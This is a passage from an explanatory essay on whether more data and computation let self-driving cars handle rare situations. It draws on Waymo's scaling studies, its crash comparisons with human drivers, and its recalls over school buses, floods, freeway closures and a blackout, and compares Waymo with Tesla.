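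An open-loop test compares a model's predicted path with what a human driver did next, and mistakes have no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the model steers a simulated car, so a small error can put the car in an odd position from which it makes a larger one. Earlier researchers had often found that models with good open-loop scores did badly in closed-loop tests. Baniodeh and colleagues ran 30-second closed-loop simulations and found that failures also fell as computation grew. They counted a failure whenever the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

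So scale does seem to improve driving as well as prediction, at least in simulation. We learn less from the study about rare events. The researchers counted waiting too long at a junction as a failure, just like a collision, and they increased data and model size together, so we can't tell how much the data contributed. Their curves also fitted better with a constant term, like the error floors in the solubility study. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this term comes from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the sparse description of each scene. The sparse description would be a case of Larson's empirical constraint, because a model that receives only positions, sizes and speeds can't learn what a police officer's raised hand means, however much driving data it has.

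Some evidence suggests that choosing the data helps. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zheng and colleagues used 4 million demonstrations from 23 kinds of scenario and found significant gains from increasing the share of rare ones. This fits the robot experiments, in which recordings from new rooms helped more than further recordings from old ones. Waymo's cars can also learn from other people's driving. In the 2025 study, ten miles of observed driving by other road users were about as useful as two or three miles driven by Waymo's own safety drivers.

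### The crash record

Waymo regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The latest comparison covers the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The rates are per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
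| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can check it because Waymo publishes the data behind its results and takes the crashes from reports it must file with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For the human crash rates, it used police records from the same counties, left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raised the human injury crash rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

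NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. The reduction was still 90% when Swiss Re compared Waymo only with recent human-driven cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

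The figure for serious injuries is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers, so the true reduction could plausibly be as low as 85%. The comparison also excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Even so, driverless cars are injuring far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of Larson's prediction.

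Waymo's crash figures don't show that its software handles unfamiliar situations better than people do. People mostly crash in familiar ones, because they speed, drink or look at their phones. Waymo had 15 injury crashes in collisions between vehicles at intersections, while the human rate implies 404. Software that never gets tired or distracted can crash much less often than people overall and still handle unfamiliar situations worse than they do.

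### Buses, floods and closed roads

School buses are common, but in 2025 they exposed a fault in Waymo's self-driving cars that ordinary driving had not. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

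Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an update on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved the car forward. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority, and had updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

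The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week during the seven weeks spanned by the citations, so it received roughly one citation per million miles. A million miles of testing would have had about a 40% chance of missing the fault. More recordings of school buses might not have prevented the fault either, because it came from how a new prediction method interacted with an old feature.

The software fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus,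 so human drivers are not a reliable standard here. In November, NHTSA began investigating whether the 2025 fix had worked, since most of the incidents came after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

Floods are closer to what Larson had in mind. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek, where crews recovered it four days later. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that another Waymo taxi had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April. On fast roads, the software could slow a car for standing water but still let it drive in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and suspended its service in San Antonio. NHTSA (2026) describes an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps, with the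 final remedy still in development.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports another recall in June, after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, where they could continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid these zones, according to NHTSA. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and over a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The data in the 2025 scaling study already included construction zones and road closures, so having some examples of a situation evidently doesn't guarantee that a car will handle every version of it. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, so its 82% and 95%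 figures don't cover these freeway failures.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led robotaxis to stop in traffic, causing gridlock, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and that so many requests arrived at once that the answers were slow. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help. Asking a person works well for rare cases that occur one at a time, but answers can be slow when a blackout presents the same case to hundreds of cars at once.

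### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo's driving model is one part of a larger system. Its cars also use detailed maps and combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo (2026) also describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the model generates against physical limits and traffic laws, and a simulator for finding difficult cases. The company argues that a single network that turns camera images into steering commands would be too hard to inspect. That worry is reasonable, though Waymo is also defending its own product.

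Tesla's approach is much closer to that single network. It relies on cameras without lidar and trains on video from its customers' cars, which have driven billions of miles with a person supervising the software. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla had yet to match Waymo's scale and reach in driverless taxis, although Tesla should be far ahead if success depended only on the volume of driving.

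This is some evidence against relying on data volume alone, but it is a poor experiment because the two companies also differ in their sensors, their costs and how long they have worked on driverless taxis. Tesla's approach could spread faster if it succeeds, since it depends less on mapping each city. Their safety is even harder to compare. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions 58 incident reports behind an NHTSA investigation of Tesla's technology, but it doesn't give the miles driven, and those cars had a person at the wheel who was supposed to step in.

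Customers' cars have one advantage for rare events, because millions of them will encounter more flooded roads than a few thousand taxis will. But most of the video they record is uneventful, so Tesla benefits only if it can find the useful seconds and give them enough weight in training.

### What dealt with the rare cases

Nobody outside Waymo can say how much of its safety record is due to data, because the company hasn't published results for the same car trained on less data. But the recall documents do describe remedies for particular failures. These are a change of priorities in the software, limits on the weather and roads the cars can drive in, new maps and a planned detector for construction zones. Waymo may well have trained that detector on chosen or simulated examples, but the documents don't mention this. None of them suggests that the company just waited for the fleet to do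 more of the same kind of driving.

Some of these remedies only avoid the rare case. A car that stays off the freeway, for example, hasn't learned to recognise a closed ramp. Avoidance is a sensible way to run a taxi service, and it helps explain how Waymo could become safer than human drivers without learning to handle the whole long tail of rare events. But we can't infer from Waymo's record how well its cars would meet the Mind Matters reviewer's standard for full automation, which is driving on any road in any weather.

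Larson was right that the cars would keep making mistakes in new situations, but he seems to have overestimated how often a car has to understand an unfamiliar thing to drive safely. If lidar detects something solid ahead, the car can brake whether the object is a sofa or a parade float, so thousands of rare objects call for the same response. The failures behind the recalls mostly involved signals whose meaning determines the right action, such as a stop arm, a closure sign or an officer's gesture. Five kinds of failure are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit what Larson's view would predict.

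The Good-Turing estimate can track how much of the tail is left. If five of a year's 50 incidents were each the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident would be of a new type would be about 10%. Regulators could publish that figure every year, along with the number of incidents per million miles. If both fell while the cars were taking on freeways, snow and heavy rain, the cars would be learning to handle rare cases. A drop that came only from Waymo putting more roads off limits would leave those cases unsolved.
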